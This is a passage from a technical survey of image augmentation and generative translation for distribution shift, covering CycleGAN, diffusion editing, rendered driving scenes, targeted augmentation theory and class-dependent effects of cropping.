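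The return trip should prevent this, since *F* would have to put each missing person back in the right place, but it can fail in two ways. First, *F* can undo a consistent error made by *G*. When Zhu and colleagues translated street photographs into label maps, their network sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. If *F* swaps them back, the cycle loss is no higher than for a correct translation. Second, *G* can hide information in its output. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps encoded details of the source image in a faint, high-frequency pattern that people can hardly see. *G* could erase a pedestrian and leave such a pattern, from which *F* restores the figure.

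In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) measured the effect on synthetic brain scans. They trained 11 CycleGANs to translate between two types of MRI scan that show the same tissue with different contrast. Half of the source scans contained a tumour in every case, but the share of target scans with one varied from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new scans and ran a tumour classifier on the results. The classifier found tumours more often when more of the target scans had contained them. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the added and missing tumours are also visible in the sample images.

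These mixtures are deliberately extreme, and Cohen and colleagues object to using such scans for diagnosis but not for training. But a translated scan that has lost its tumour and is still labelled "tumour" violates premise 3.

*Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) uses the term "semantic flipping" for features that a translator hallucinates because the two image collections differ in content. In night scenes, these are usually lights. According to *Bridging Day and Night* (2026), existing translators often add fake taillights and red or green signals outside the boxes that mark real objects. Training on these images penalizes an object detector for reporting a convincing taillight, because no box marks a car there. The paper's proposed method looks for such features in the background during translation and pushes them away from the typical features of real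 cars and traffic lights.

A simpler precaution is to choose winter or night photographs from streets with similar traffic. If the source images have detailed labels, the training loss can also use them. *GANtruth* (Bujwid, Azizpour and colleagues, 2018) trains a translator to preserve the known segmentation, distances and individual objects of each driving scene.

### Editing with diffusion models

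A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes each image *x*₀ with random noise ε,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

and the network learns to predict the noise. The value of ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time.

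A diffusion model can edit a photograph by denoising a partly noised copy of it. At ᾱ = 0.9, the copy is 0.95 times the photograph plus 0.32 times the noise, and denoising changes little beyond fine texture. At ᾱ = 0.1, the two weights are swapped, and denoising can cover the street with snow but can also move or remove a parked car.

A written prompt such as "a residential street in heavy snow" steers the denoising. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

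$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}})$$

A larger *w* gives the prompt more influence over the image. Some models accept an instruction, such as "make it winter", instead of a description. In either case, the developer needs no winter photographs because the model's training data already includes them. However, the text doesn't fix the positions of objects in the image.

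ControlNet provides this control by training an extra branch for an existing diffusion model while leaving the original network unchanged. The branch takes a map of the scene extracted from the summer photograph, such as its depth, edges or segmentation, and guides the denoising towards an image with the same layout.

A single map can leave out details that the labels depend on. A segmentation map, for example, marks the road as one region and usually omits the paint on it. *AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) reports that an earlier system guided by segmentation maps lost lane markers, broke up road markings, distorted vehicles and failed to preserve the text on signs. A label that records which sign governs which lane would be useless on such an image. Noguchi therefore uses segmentation, depth and edges together. These maps can conflict at the same spot, so another module selects one of them for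 each small patch. Adding this module improved all four of the paper's measures of preserved structure. The full system preserved depth, edges and objects better than DGInStyle, which relies on segmentation maps, but preserved the segmentation less well.

Adding more maps makes it harder to simulate a condition that should change the scene. An edge map of a summer street outlines the lane markings and the leaves. If the diffusion model follows the map closely, the paint stays visible and the trees stay full, regardless of the prompt. If it follows the map loosely, snow can cover the paint, which makes the old label wrong.

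### Video, several cameras and explicit control

Editing video frames separately can make patches of snow appear and vanish from one frame to the next. Video diffusion models reduce this by denoising many frames together. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5 (2025) works this way and takes ControlNet-style guidance as well as a text prompt.

When a car has several cameras, the simulated conditions must also match across their views. If a snowdrift appears at the edge of one camera's view but not where the next camera's view overlaps it, a model that combines the views will receive contradictory evidence. Driving world models, which generate video of traffic from inputs such as a road layout or the car's movements, can address this by generating the views together, as GAIA-2 (2025) does. If the developer supplies the layout, the layout also provides the labels, as long as the video follows it.

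Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWeather4D*, seek finer control by combining the optical approach with diffusion. Their program converts a driving video in four stages:

1. Networks estimate the distance, orientation, colour and roughness of the surface at every pixel. Laser measurements, or the known height of the camera, convert the distances to metres.
2. A geometry pass changes the surfaces. Snow builds up on those that face upwards, and puddles alter the colour and roughness of the road and add ripples.
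3. A light pass recalculates the illumination. At night it treats street lamps and headlights as spotlights at particular positions in space, and in fog it gives them halos.
4. A diffusion model partly noises and denoises the result to add the texture of real footage, guided by edges.

The edges in the last stage come from the altered video, not the original. Once snow has covered a lane marking, the edge map no longer includes its outline, so the guidance doesn't bring the marking back. This avoids the conflict between keeping the layout and changing the season.

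One test compared AutoWeather4D, which uses explicit geometry, with Cosmos-Transfer2.5 on 120 driving videos converted into rain, snow, fog and night. It checked whether the vehicles had stayed in place by running a vehicle detector on the converted videos and comparing its boxes with the true ones. The average overlap was 0.915 for AutoWeather4D and 0.913 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, so explicit geometry made almost no difference on this measure. However, explicit geometry lets a developer thicken the fog in steps or switch on one street lamp while everything else stays the same, which Cosmos-Transfer2.5 does not offer. The test used one camera at a time and did not measure agreement between views.

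The core editing takes 2 seconds per video for rain, 68 seconds for snow and nearly three minutes each for night and fog on one graphics processor. Identifying the objects adds about two minutes. Older methods that build a separate 3D model of each scene take up to an hour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not capture effects such as the splash from a wheel, and that it is hard to add heavy fog while keeping distant objects recognisable.

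### Fully rendered scenes

In a rendered scene, the developer decides which roads, buildings, vehicles and people appear. The program places them, and a renderer calculates the light that reaches a virtual camera. Because the renderer records which object each pixel shows, the labels are exact, as are the distances. The developer can render the same street in July and January, or a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a van, in every kind of weather.

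Hahner and colleagues built their fog dataset from Synscapes, a set of 25,000 rendered street images. A program assembles a new scene for each image, so the set is more varied than images from a drive through one virtual city. The renderer simulates the sun and sky, the materials, and the camera's lens and sensor. Another rendered dataset, SYNTHIA, includes streets in different seasons, weather and lighting.

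Training on rendered winter streets instead of summer photographs replaces the shift from summer to winter with a shift from rendered images to real ones. A designer or a program has to create each object and texture, and a model can learn regularities that exist only in the rendering. For example, if every rendered pedestrian comes from the same 50 figures, a model might recognise those figures and miss other people.

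Image translation can make rendered streets look more like photographs. Huang and colleagues did this with SYNTHIA and Cityscapes, and the label-preserving method of Bujwid and colleagues is also well suited to it. But translation can remove or add objects, so the labels may no longer be exact.

### A summer street in winter

Suppose a generative model turns a July photograph of a residential street, which already has several kinds of label, into a January scene with 10 cm of snow on the ground.

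| Label from July | What changes | Is it still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Building pixels | Walls stay where they were | Yes |
| Tree pixels | Leaves disappear and expose walls and sky | Often not, within the crown of the tree |
| Lane markings | Snow covers the paint | Not as visible paint; still correct as the position of the lane |
| Boundary between road and pavement | Snow hides the kerb | Correct, but the image may no longer show where it is |
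| Boxes around parked cars | Snow on the roof raises the outline | Nearly; the top edge is slightly low |
| Boxes around pedestrians | Nothing, if the model has kept the people | Yes, after a check |
| Traffic signs | Snow or a generation error may obscure the face | The position is; the meaning needs a check |
| Distance to each surface | The ground rises, and gaps open between branches | Nearly on the road; often not in the trees |

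An unpaired translator trained on winter photographs that mostly show snow-covered roads hides the lane markings in a summer image and leaves no record of the change. A diffusion model that follows the edges in the summer image keeps the markings, so their label stays valid, but the result shows a ploughed road. A model trained only on such pictures is not prepared for unploughed roads.

Because AutoWeather4D places the snow, it could in principle record which pixels the snow covers and correct the labels, but Liu and colleagues kept the original labels in their segmentation experiment. A renderer can supply labels for both the visible surface and the road marking under the snow, so the developer can choose whichever suits the task. For example, a model that only detects visible paint needs a different label from one that keeps a car in its lane.

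### Rejecting bad images

Developers can't inspect tens of thousands of generated images by eye, but they can automate part of the checking, for example by running an object detector on the original and generated images and comparing the results. Noguchi measures how well objects are preserved with an F1 score, which combines the share of original objects that survive with the share of objects detected in the generated image that were also in the original. When used to filter images, this score doesn't distinguish lost objects from invented ones. An image that keeps eight of ten cars gets 0.89, and so does one that keeps all eight of its cars and adds two more. It is better to count losses and additions separately, because a lost car makes an existing label wrong, while an invented car has no label.

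Other measures compare segmentation, depth and edges before and after the edit. Which one to use depends on the condition being simulated. Edges should hardly change when a clear street is made overcast, but if a July street is edited to add snow and all its edges stay the same, the edit has probably not changed enough.

All these checks depend on networks that may fail in the simulated condition. If a detector can't find a car in a dark image, either the generator erased the car or the detector works badly at night. A strict filter rejects the image in both cases, which may leave too few difficult images, as in the construction-site dataset. Looking at a random sample of the rejected images would show which cause is more common.

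A translated image can also pass a check when its content has changed. In some of the brain scans that Cohen and colleagues examined, the classifier classified every translator's output correctly, but the tumour shrank or grew depending on the mix of scans in the target collection. Such an image could keep the label "tumour", but an outline of the original tumour's edge would no longer fit. A small cycle loss is weak evidence because *F* may be using a hidden pattern to reconstruct the original image, which is also why the loss fails in training.

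Rendered images are simpler to filter because the program records how it made them. Hahner and colleagues found that their fog turned blue under cloudless skies because the program took its colour from a pixel of blue sky. Synscapes stores the sky contrast for each image, with low values for overcast skies and high values for direct sun, so a developer could exclude sunny scenes without analysing any pixels.

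The table sets the generative and rendered methods beside the optical models of the previous section.

| | Optical models | Unpaired translation | Diffusion editing | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Labelled photographs and depth | Labelled source photographs and unlabelled target ones | Labelled photographs and a pretrained model | 3D objects and rules for arranging them |
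| Control | Physical settings, such as visibility in metres | Choice of target collection; a style code in MUNIT | Prompt, strength of the edit and layout maps; single lamps and surfaces in AutoWeather4D | Everything in the scene |
| Realism | Good for haze and noise; no change of season | Takes on the look of real target photographs, sometimes with false objects | Can add snow, wet roads and lights; small details may distort | Consistent light and geometry; less variety than real streets |
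| Cost | Low for each image | Collecting photographs and training; low for each image afterwards | Many denoising steps for each image | High at the start, plus rendering time |
| Label risk | Low, except where the condition hides an object | High: erased, added or exchanged objects | Moderate with layout maps, high without | Very low, unless translation follows |

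## What a transformation must change and what it must preserve

A generated winter image can keep every object in place, so its labels stay correct, but lose information that a model needs to predict them. Premise 3 covers both lost information and incorrect labels. Lost information is harder to notice because the image looks normal and its labels still match it.

Gao and colleagues propose a way to decide which features of a training example to vary and which to preserve. They prove that it works in a simple mathematical model and test it on photographs, tissue slides and sound recordings.

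### Four kinds of feature

Their leading example is iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A model learns from 243 cameras and then has to identify the species in photographs from cameras it has never seen. Each camera stays in one place, so its photographs all have nearly the same background. The features of these photographs fall into four groups, depending on whether they help to predict the species and whether they differ from camera to camera:

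| | Helps to predict the species | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar at every camera** | Object features, such as the animal's shape | Noise, such as which way the animal faces |
| **Differs between cameras** | Useful domain-dependent features, such as the habitat | Misleading domain-dependent features, such as whether there are two trees or three |

Gao and colleagues call the useful features robust and the misleading ones spurious, which explains the subscripts in the formulas below.

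Habitat helps identify a species because some cameras stand in dry Kenyan savanna and others in Guatemalan forest, where a wild African elephant is very unlikely to appear. Animals in the images are often blurred, distant or half hidden, so the model sometimes needs the background to identify them.

The trees in the background have no real connection with the species, but an accidental correlation can appear when there are few cameras. Suppose only one training camera has recorded elephants, and a dead tree stands in its view. The dead tree then predicts elephants perfectly in the training data. Photographs from other cameras would weaken this correlation, but another 10,000 from the same camera would not.

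The density of fog in a street photograph is usually a misleading feature, since it doesn't change whether an object is a car. Darkness can be informative, because a wildlife photograph taken at night is more likely to show a nocturnal animal. Randomly darkening daytime photographs therefore weakens a connection that the model could have used.

### Generic, domain-invariant and targeted augmentation

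If an input is a function of the four kinds of feature, three kinds of augmentation differ only in which of them they replace with random values, marked here with a prime:

$$A_{\text{generic}}(x) = f(x_{\text{obj}},\, x'_{\text{noise}},\, x_{\text{robust}},\, x_{\text{spu}})$$
$$A_{\text{invariant}}(x) = f(x_{\text{obj}},\, x_{\text{noise}},\, x'_{\text{robust}},\, x'_{\text{spu}})$$
$$A_{\text{targeted}}(x) = f(x_{\text{obj}},\, x_{\text{noise}},\, x_{\text{robust}},\, x'_{\text{spu}})$$

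Flipping the photograph is a generic augmentation, and the model can still use the dead tree as a clue that an elephant is present. Cutting out the elephant and pasting it onto any empty background is domain-invariant. This breaks the connection with the dead tree, but it can also put the elephant in a scene from Guatemala, where there are no wild elephants. To target only the misleading features, the developer can paste the elephant onto empty backgrounds from cameras that have recorded elephants, which varies the trees while keeping the habitat roughly right.

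### The effect in a linear model

To compare the three, Gao and colleagues analyse a case in which every feature is a number. Each camera *d* has hidden attributes, of which *p*_robust describe its habitat and *p*_spu its incidental background. They vary between cameras with variance τ², and a photograph reveals each of them only roughly, with noise of variance σ². The label is also a number:

$$y = x_{\text{obj}} \cdot \beta_{\text{obj}} \;+\; h_d \cdot \beta_{\text{robust}} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

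Here *h*_d holds the habitat attributes of camera *d*, the βs are weights and ε is random error. The incidental background does not appear in the formula. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² compares the differences between cameras with the differences between photographs from one camera, and the analysis assumes it is greater than 1.

The model is a least-squares fit to unlimited photographs from *D* training cameras. New cameras come from the same distribution as the training ones. Even the best linear model makes some error because its inputs measure habitat with noise, so the theorems bound the average error above that minimum. The bounds below are in units of τ²‖β_robust‖², the variation in the label that habitat accounts for.

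**Without augmentation**, or with generic augmentation, if *D* is less than the total number of domain-dependent dimensions *p*_dom (Theorem 1):

$$\text{excess} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1 - \frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

The attributes of *D* cameras vary in only *D* independent directions, so the model can learn nothing about the others. On average, those other directions contain a share 1 − *D*/*p*_dom of the true habitat weights (measured by squared length). On its training cameras, the model partly compensates by giving weight to incidental features that happen to accompany the habitat, but this fails on new cameras. Generic augmentation gives the same result because it leaves all the domain-dependent features unchanged.

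**With targeted augmentation** (Theorem 2):

$$\text{excess} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

The number *r* is any value between 0 and 1 for which

$$D > \frac{2\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{(1-r)^2}$$

A larger *r* gives a tighter bound but requires more cameras. The bound no longer depends on the number of misleading dimensions, because the model learns to give them no weight.

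With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess error is exactly γ²/(1+γ²), regardless of the number of cameras (Theorem 4). The model doesn't use habitat, so it can't learn anything about habitat from more cameras.

With γ² = 10, 5 useful dimensions, 500 misleading ones and 200 training cameras, the first bound is 10/11 × (1 − 200/505), or 0.55. The second bound, at *r* = 0.2, requires more than 181 cameras, so it holds here and equals 0.063.

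| Augmentation | Excess error |
|---|---|
| None or generic | At least 0.55 |
| Targeted | At most 0.063 |
| Domain-invariant | 0.91 |

The best linear model has an error of 0.09 in the same units because its information about habitat is noisy. Domain-invariant augmentation adds 0.91, which brings the total to 1.00, the same as if the model had no information about habitat. The proof of Theorem 1 also implies that the excess error without augmentation cannot exceed 0.91, so with unlimited photographs per camera, randomizing everything is never better than using no augmentation.

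Theorem 3 gives a range of *D* in which targeted augmentation is guaranteed to perform better on average. With these numbers, the range is 240 to 311 cameras. This range is conservative, since the two bounds already prove an advantage at 200 cameras.

### What the linear model leaves out

The analysis assumes that the transformation replaces the misleading features perfectly and changes nothing else. This is harder to do with real images, which do not store habitat and trees as separate numbers. Cutting out an animal, for example, leaves an edge that a network could learn to detect (premise 5).

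It also assumes that the random replacements follow the true distribution of those features across all domains. The training cameras can provide examples of that distribution, but clear photographs contain no fog, so the developer has to supply the range of fog densities from outside knowledge. The theorems do not cover cases where that range is wrong. They therefore apply more directly to new cameras and new hospitals than to weather absent from the source data.

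Unlimited photographs per camera are unrealistic too, so Gao and colleagues simulated limited data. With 100,000 examples in total, the results followed the theory. With only 5,000, generic augmentation did reduce the error on new domains, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples by their noise. Domain-invariant augmentation had lower error than generic augmentation or no augmentation when there were few domains, but higher error than both when there were many. Targeted augmentation had much lower error than generic augmentation up to about 1,000 domains.

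### Tests on cameras, hospitals and microphones

The experiments use three datasets, including iWildCam and Camelyon17. In Camelyon17, the task is to decide whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains a tumour. Dye colour is misleading, while features related to cancer stage are useful but also differ between hospitals, because the hospitals see different patients. The targeted augmentation varies the strength of the dyes and does not change the shapes of the cells.

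BirdCalls contains 4,897 five-second recordings from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon and the north-eastern United States. A model must identify which of 31 species is calling, if any. Microphone noise is misleading, but the sounds of local insects are useful because they indicate the region. The targeted augmentation pastes each call onto a bird-free recording from the same region, then varies the apparent microphone settings.

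The test scores below come from cameras, hospitals or microphones not used in training. The score for iWildCam and BirdCalls is macro F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications for each species and averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Camelyon17 is scored by accuracy.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Best baseline | Pasting onto any background | Targeted |
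|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.2 | 75.3 | – | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

The baselines include generic augmentations and several algorithms that train a model to ignore differences between domains. The best baseline on iWildCam and Camelyon17 was RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard image edits. On BirdCalls, it was a random filter that removes high or low frequencies. Some generic augmentations hurt performance. For example, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, scored worse than no augmentation on both image datasets, possibly because it also disturbs the object and the useful features.

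The column for pasting onto any background shows the effect of not preserving habitat. Targeted augmentation's gain fell from 6.3 points to 4.5 on iWildCam and from 10.0 to 5.9 on BirdCalls. Pasting onto any background still beat the best baseline on both datasets, although it would have been the worst choice in the linear model with unlimited data. These results fit the simulations with limited data better than the theorems, and BirdCalls has only 2,089 training clips. If training data is scarce, a developer who can't tell which background features are useful may therefore do better to vary all of them than none.

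Gao and colleagues also checked whether their rule for iWildCam, which uses only backgrounds from cameras that have recorded the same species, preserves habitat. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from the same country, where they could infer the country, scored 36.7 and their rule scored 36.5, so the rule seems to be a good substitute for location data. It can't help a species that only one camera has recorded, because every permitted background comes from that camera and contains the same trees.

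The gain on Camelyon17 is by far the largest, probably because patches with and without tumours differ in average colour in the three training hospitals, so a model can do well there by applying a colour threshold. The model trained with varied dyes scored higher in a new hospital (90.5%) than the unaugmented model did on held-out patches from the training hospitals (89.3%). The researchers averaged the results of 20 training runs, which reduces the effect of luck in training but does not show how much the result would vary from one new hospital to another.

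On iWildCam, targeted augmentation also improved effective robustness: the model scored higher on new cameras than its score on familiar cameras would predict, given the trend among ordinary models. Models trained with generic augmentations scored about as the trend predicts. The algorithms for ignoring domains also beat the prediction, but most of them scored lower on new cameras than a model trained without augmentation. These results all come from networks of modest size. With a large pretrained network, the same augmentations added only one or two points.

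### Augmentation without knowledge of the dataset

Someone has to know that dye is misleading and habitat is useful. The pasting method also needs an outline of every animal, or a box around every bird call. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without this knowledge by using one recipe for all datasets.

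Their method relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its stripes lie. The phases carry most of the information about shapes, and the amplitudes carry much of the overall appearance, such as colour and contrast. To augment an image *x*₁ with an image *x*₂ from another domain, the program:

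1. mixes part of the amplitudes, $A = (1-\lambda)A_1 + \lambda A_2$, and keeps the phases of *x*₁, which gives an image $\hat{x}_f$
2. blends the original pixels, $\hat{x}_p = (1-\lambda_1)x_1 + \lambda_1 x_2$, to restore fine detail that the first step can damage
3. combines the two, $\hat{x} = (1-\lambda_2)\hat{x}_f + \lambda_2 \hat{x}_p$, and keeps the label of *x*₁.

If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5, a quarter of the final image consists of the pixels of *x*₂, like a faint double exposure. The researchers tested each step separately on the three datasets above and on Galaxy10, where the task is to classify the shapes of galaxies photographed by two telescopes:

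| Mixing during fine-tuning | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 50.5 |
| Frequencies only | 34.2 | 95.3 | 35.1 | 58.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3 | 38.3 | 62.3 |

Wang and colleagues first trained their network on unlabelled images that included the target domain, so their 96.3% on Camelyon17 is not comparable with the 90.5% for dye variation. Their network reached 91.4% before any mixing, so mixing added 4.9 points. On iWildCam, their full method scored slightly less than the 36.5 that pasting achieved without target images.

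Blending pixels alone lowered the score on Camelyon17 by 21.6 points. One likely reason is that overlaying two tissue slides damages the object features by mixing up the cells whose shapes reveal the tumour. The paper that introduced the full method describes it as also varying the useful domain-dependent features, so it does not protect habitat and is "targeted" in a looser sense than Gao and colleagues intended.

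Wang and colleagues also measure what an augmentation does to the data. They train a classifier to distinguish two groups of images and use its error rate to estimate how much the groups overlap. Ideally, tumour patches from two hospitals should overlap a lot, while tumour patches from one and healthy patches from the other should not. The ratio of the first overlap to the second was 7.5 without augmentation and 40 with their method. Varying the dyes gave a ratio of 7.25, which would suggest slight harm, but it had raised accuracy by 25 points in the earlier experiments, so the ratio can't replace testing on images from a new hospital.

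The best mixing strength also differed between datasets, so it still needs some tuning. *D-GAP* (2025) sets the strength automatically, based on how sensitive the model is to changes in the amplitudes. Methods of this kind need images from the target conditions to mix in, so they suit a developer who has unlabelled images of fog, for example, rather than only a description of it.

### When the label outlasts the evidence

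The fog formula gives the distance at which a labelled pedestrian disappears. If the pedestrian differs from the background by 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is 102 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes (β = 0.06 per metre), the difference falls below one step at 77 m, and beyond that distance the pedestrian is practically invisible but still labelled.

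A theorem by Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, describes the consequence in general terms. Let *f*\* give the correct answer for any input, and let *f* be the trained model. If

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_s\,\|y - f^*(T_s(x))\|^2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_s\,\|y - f(T_s(x))\|^2 = 0,$$

then *f* differs from *f*\*. The first condition means that the old label is no longer the correct answer for some transformed inputs, and the second that the model has nevertheless learned to reproduce it. A model that gives the wrong answers perfectly has learned the wrong function.

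The second condition is hard to meet because many identical patches of grey carry different labels. A network can fit them all only by recognising the rest of the street and memorising who was standing there. A network that can't do this will instead learn how often each class occurs behind thick fog, which is harmless and may even be useful. The danger is greatest when the dataset is small and the network is large enough to memorise it.

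The simplest remedy is to limit the density of the fog, but then the model never trains on the worst conditions (premise 4). A second option is to exclude pixels from the training loss where the fog hides everything. The program can identify these from the transmission *t*, which it has already computed for every pixel. A third option is to change the label along with the image. Balestriero and colleagues point to MixUp, which blends two images and their labels. The equivalent for fog would be a label that becomes less certain as *t* falls.

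The same damage can occur when augmentation alters a network's internal features instead of the image. *Learning Semantic Directions for Feature Augmentation in Domain-Generalized Medical Segmentation* (2025) warns that such changes may disrupt the lesion boundary that the label describes.

### Gains on average and losses in some classes

A transformation can destroy the evidence for some classes and leave it intact for others. Balestriero and colleagues studied this with random cropping, which trains a model on a randomly chosen part of each photograph. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-50 at each minimum crop size on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. As they lowered the minimum from 100% of the image to 8%, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

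Their explanation starts with how much evidence each crop keeps. When they showed cropped photographs to existing networks, some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the image, while others became harder to recognise once less than about half remained. The same transformation therefore preserves the label for some classes but not others. This can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay also helped some classes and hurt others, and it penalizes large weights in the network without changing the images.

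The harm can persist when a developer reuses the network. Pretraining with random cropping on ImageNet lowered accuracy on one class of a different dataset, iNaturalist, from 70% to 30%, even though the second stage trained only a new final layer. A developer who simulates fog carefully may still start from a network that is weak on one important class.

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images of the classes that cropping harms, accuracy on those classes fell just as before. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the model learns to call wheels cars. Cropping the car images therefore lowers accuracy on "wheel", even if the wheel images are not cropped.

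They also found that much of the reported harm comes from ImageNet's labels, which allow only one answer per photograph. When they accepted any answer that human annotators had judged correct, the 50 worst-affected classes lost 1 percentage point on average instead of 5. The barn spider, the best-known example, did best with the strongest cropping. Of the class confusions that strong cropping made worse, about 16% were between near-synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 21% were between things that often appear together. The rest were mostly real mistakes, with 53% between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

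Kirichenko and colleagues therefore reduced cropping for the classes that the model had begun to predict wrongly more often, such as "car". For each one they chose the strength that minimised its total of missed and mistaken identifications. The table gives accuracy by ImageNet's original labels:

| Cropping | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
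| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the classes that suffer | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Reduced for 50 classes that others are mistaken for | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The last method recovers a little under half of what mild cropping would, and it barely lowers the average. Because these results use the original labels, part of the recovery may come from a change in which near-synonymous label the model predicts.

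Other researchers have proposed choosing among augmentations based on differences between classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) does this for methods that mix images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats the problem as a two-player game and reports a smaller spread in accuracy across classes on five datasets.

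Simulated fog could cause the same kind of confusion. At a distance, a motorcycle in thick fog looks much like a bicycle, so training on it with the label "motorcycle" may teach the model to mistake bicycles for motorcycles. But fog covers the whole street, so a developer can't weaken it for motorcycles alone. Leaving the hidden pixels out of the loss is the closest substitute for adjusting the fog by class, since it removes the examples that look alike and keeps the closer, clearer ones.

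An average score can hide such a loss. With 20 classes, a 20-point fall in IoU for bicycles lowers mIoU by only 1 point, and small gains in other classes can cancel that out. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting both missed and mistaken identifications. A rare class may appear in too few real fog images for this comparison to be reliable.

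## How much of the shift the training data must cover

Premise 4 requires the transformed data to cover the target conditions. A fog filter can leave every label correct and still produce data that covers too little of the weather in which the model will be used. Developers have to choose how many examples to transform, how closely those examples must resemble the real condition, which severities and combinations to include, and whether every class needs examples in every condition.

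### The share of transformed examples

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the training images with either impulse noise, which makes scattered pixels very bright or dark, or motion blur, and varied the proportion of each. They then tested the networks on images with impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of training images with impulse noise was almost zero.

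Mintun and colleagues expected this result because networks can often memorise rare examples. A small share can also be many images. With the settings from their related experiment, a network trains on about 5 million altered images, so 1% would be 50,000.

But 1% may be far too little for a car that has to drive in fog. In the experiment, the same program made the training and test noise, so the simulation matched the test conditions exactly. If artificial fog differs from real fog, a network that memorises how to handle the artificial kind may learn little that helps on the road. Fog also varies more than impulse noise does. If a developer adds fog to 1% of 3,000 photographs and saves the results, ten densities get three photographs each, and perhaps none of the three shows a motorcycle. Adding fog afresh each time a photograph is used partly avoids this problem, because over 100 passes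 each photograph appears in fog about once.

Including a large share of simulated conditions can also reduce accuracy on clear images. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained one drone detector on clear images and another on equal numbers of clear and artificially foggy ones. On clear test images, the first had a mean average precision of 0.567 out of 1 and the second 0.515, which is 9.1% lower. They tried no other proportion, so a smaller share of foggy images might have brought most of the benefit with less loss of accuracy on clear ones.

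### How close a simulated example must come

To measure how much two transformations resemble each other, Mintun and colleagues use the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. This layer describes an image *x* as a list of numbers, φ(*x*). They represent a transformation *t* by the average change it makes to that list:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\varphi(t(x)) - \varphi(x)\big]$$

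Two transformations are close if they change the features in similar ways, even if the programs behind them have nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme usually produces many different transformations. One way to compare it with a test corruption, such as simulated fog, is to measure the distance between their averages:

$$d_{\text{mean}} = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_a[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

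Here *a* is a transformation from the training scheme and *c* is one from the test corruption. The alternative that Mintun and colleagues propose is the minimal sample distance. It takes a large sample of training transformations, 𝔸, and keeps only the one that comes nearest to the average test corruption:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\|\, f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

Suppose that every transformation corresponds to a point on a line and that thick fog lies at 10. If an augmentation scheme always lands at 6, the distance between averages and the minimal sample distance are both 4. If a scheme spreads its results evenly from −10 to 10, its average is 0, so the distance between averages is 10. But some of its results land almost exactly on 10, so its minimal sample distance is close to 0. In the mixture experiment, the distance between averages grew steadily as noisy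 images became rarer, while the minimal sample distance and the error both stayed low for most proportions.

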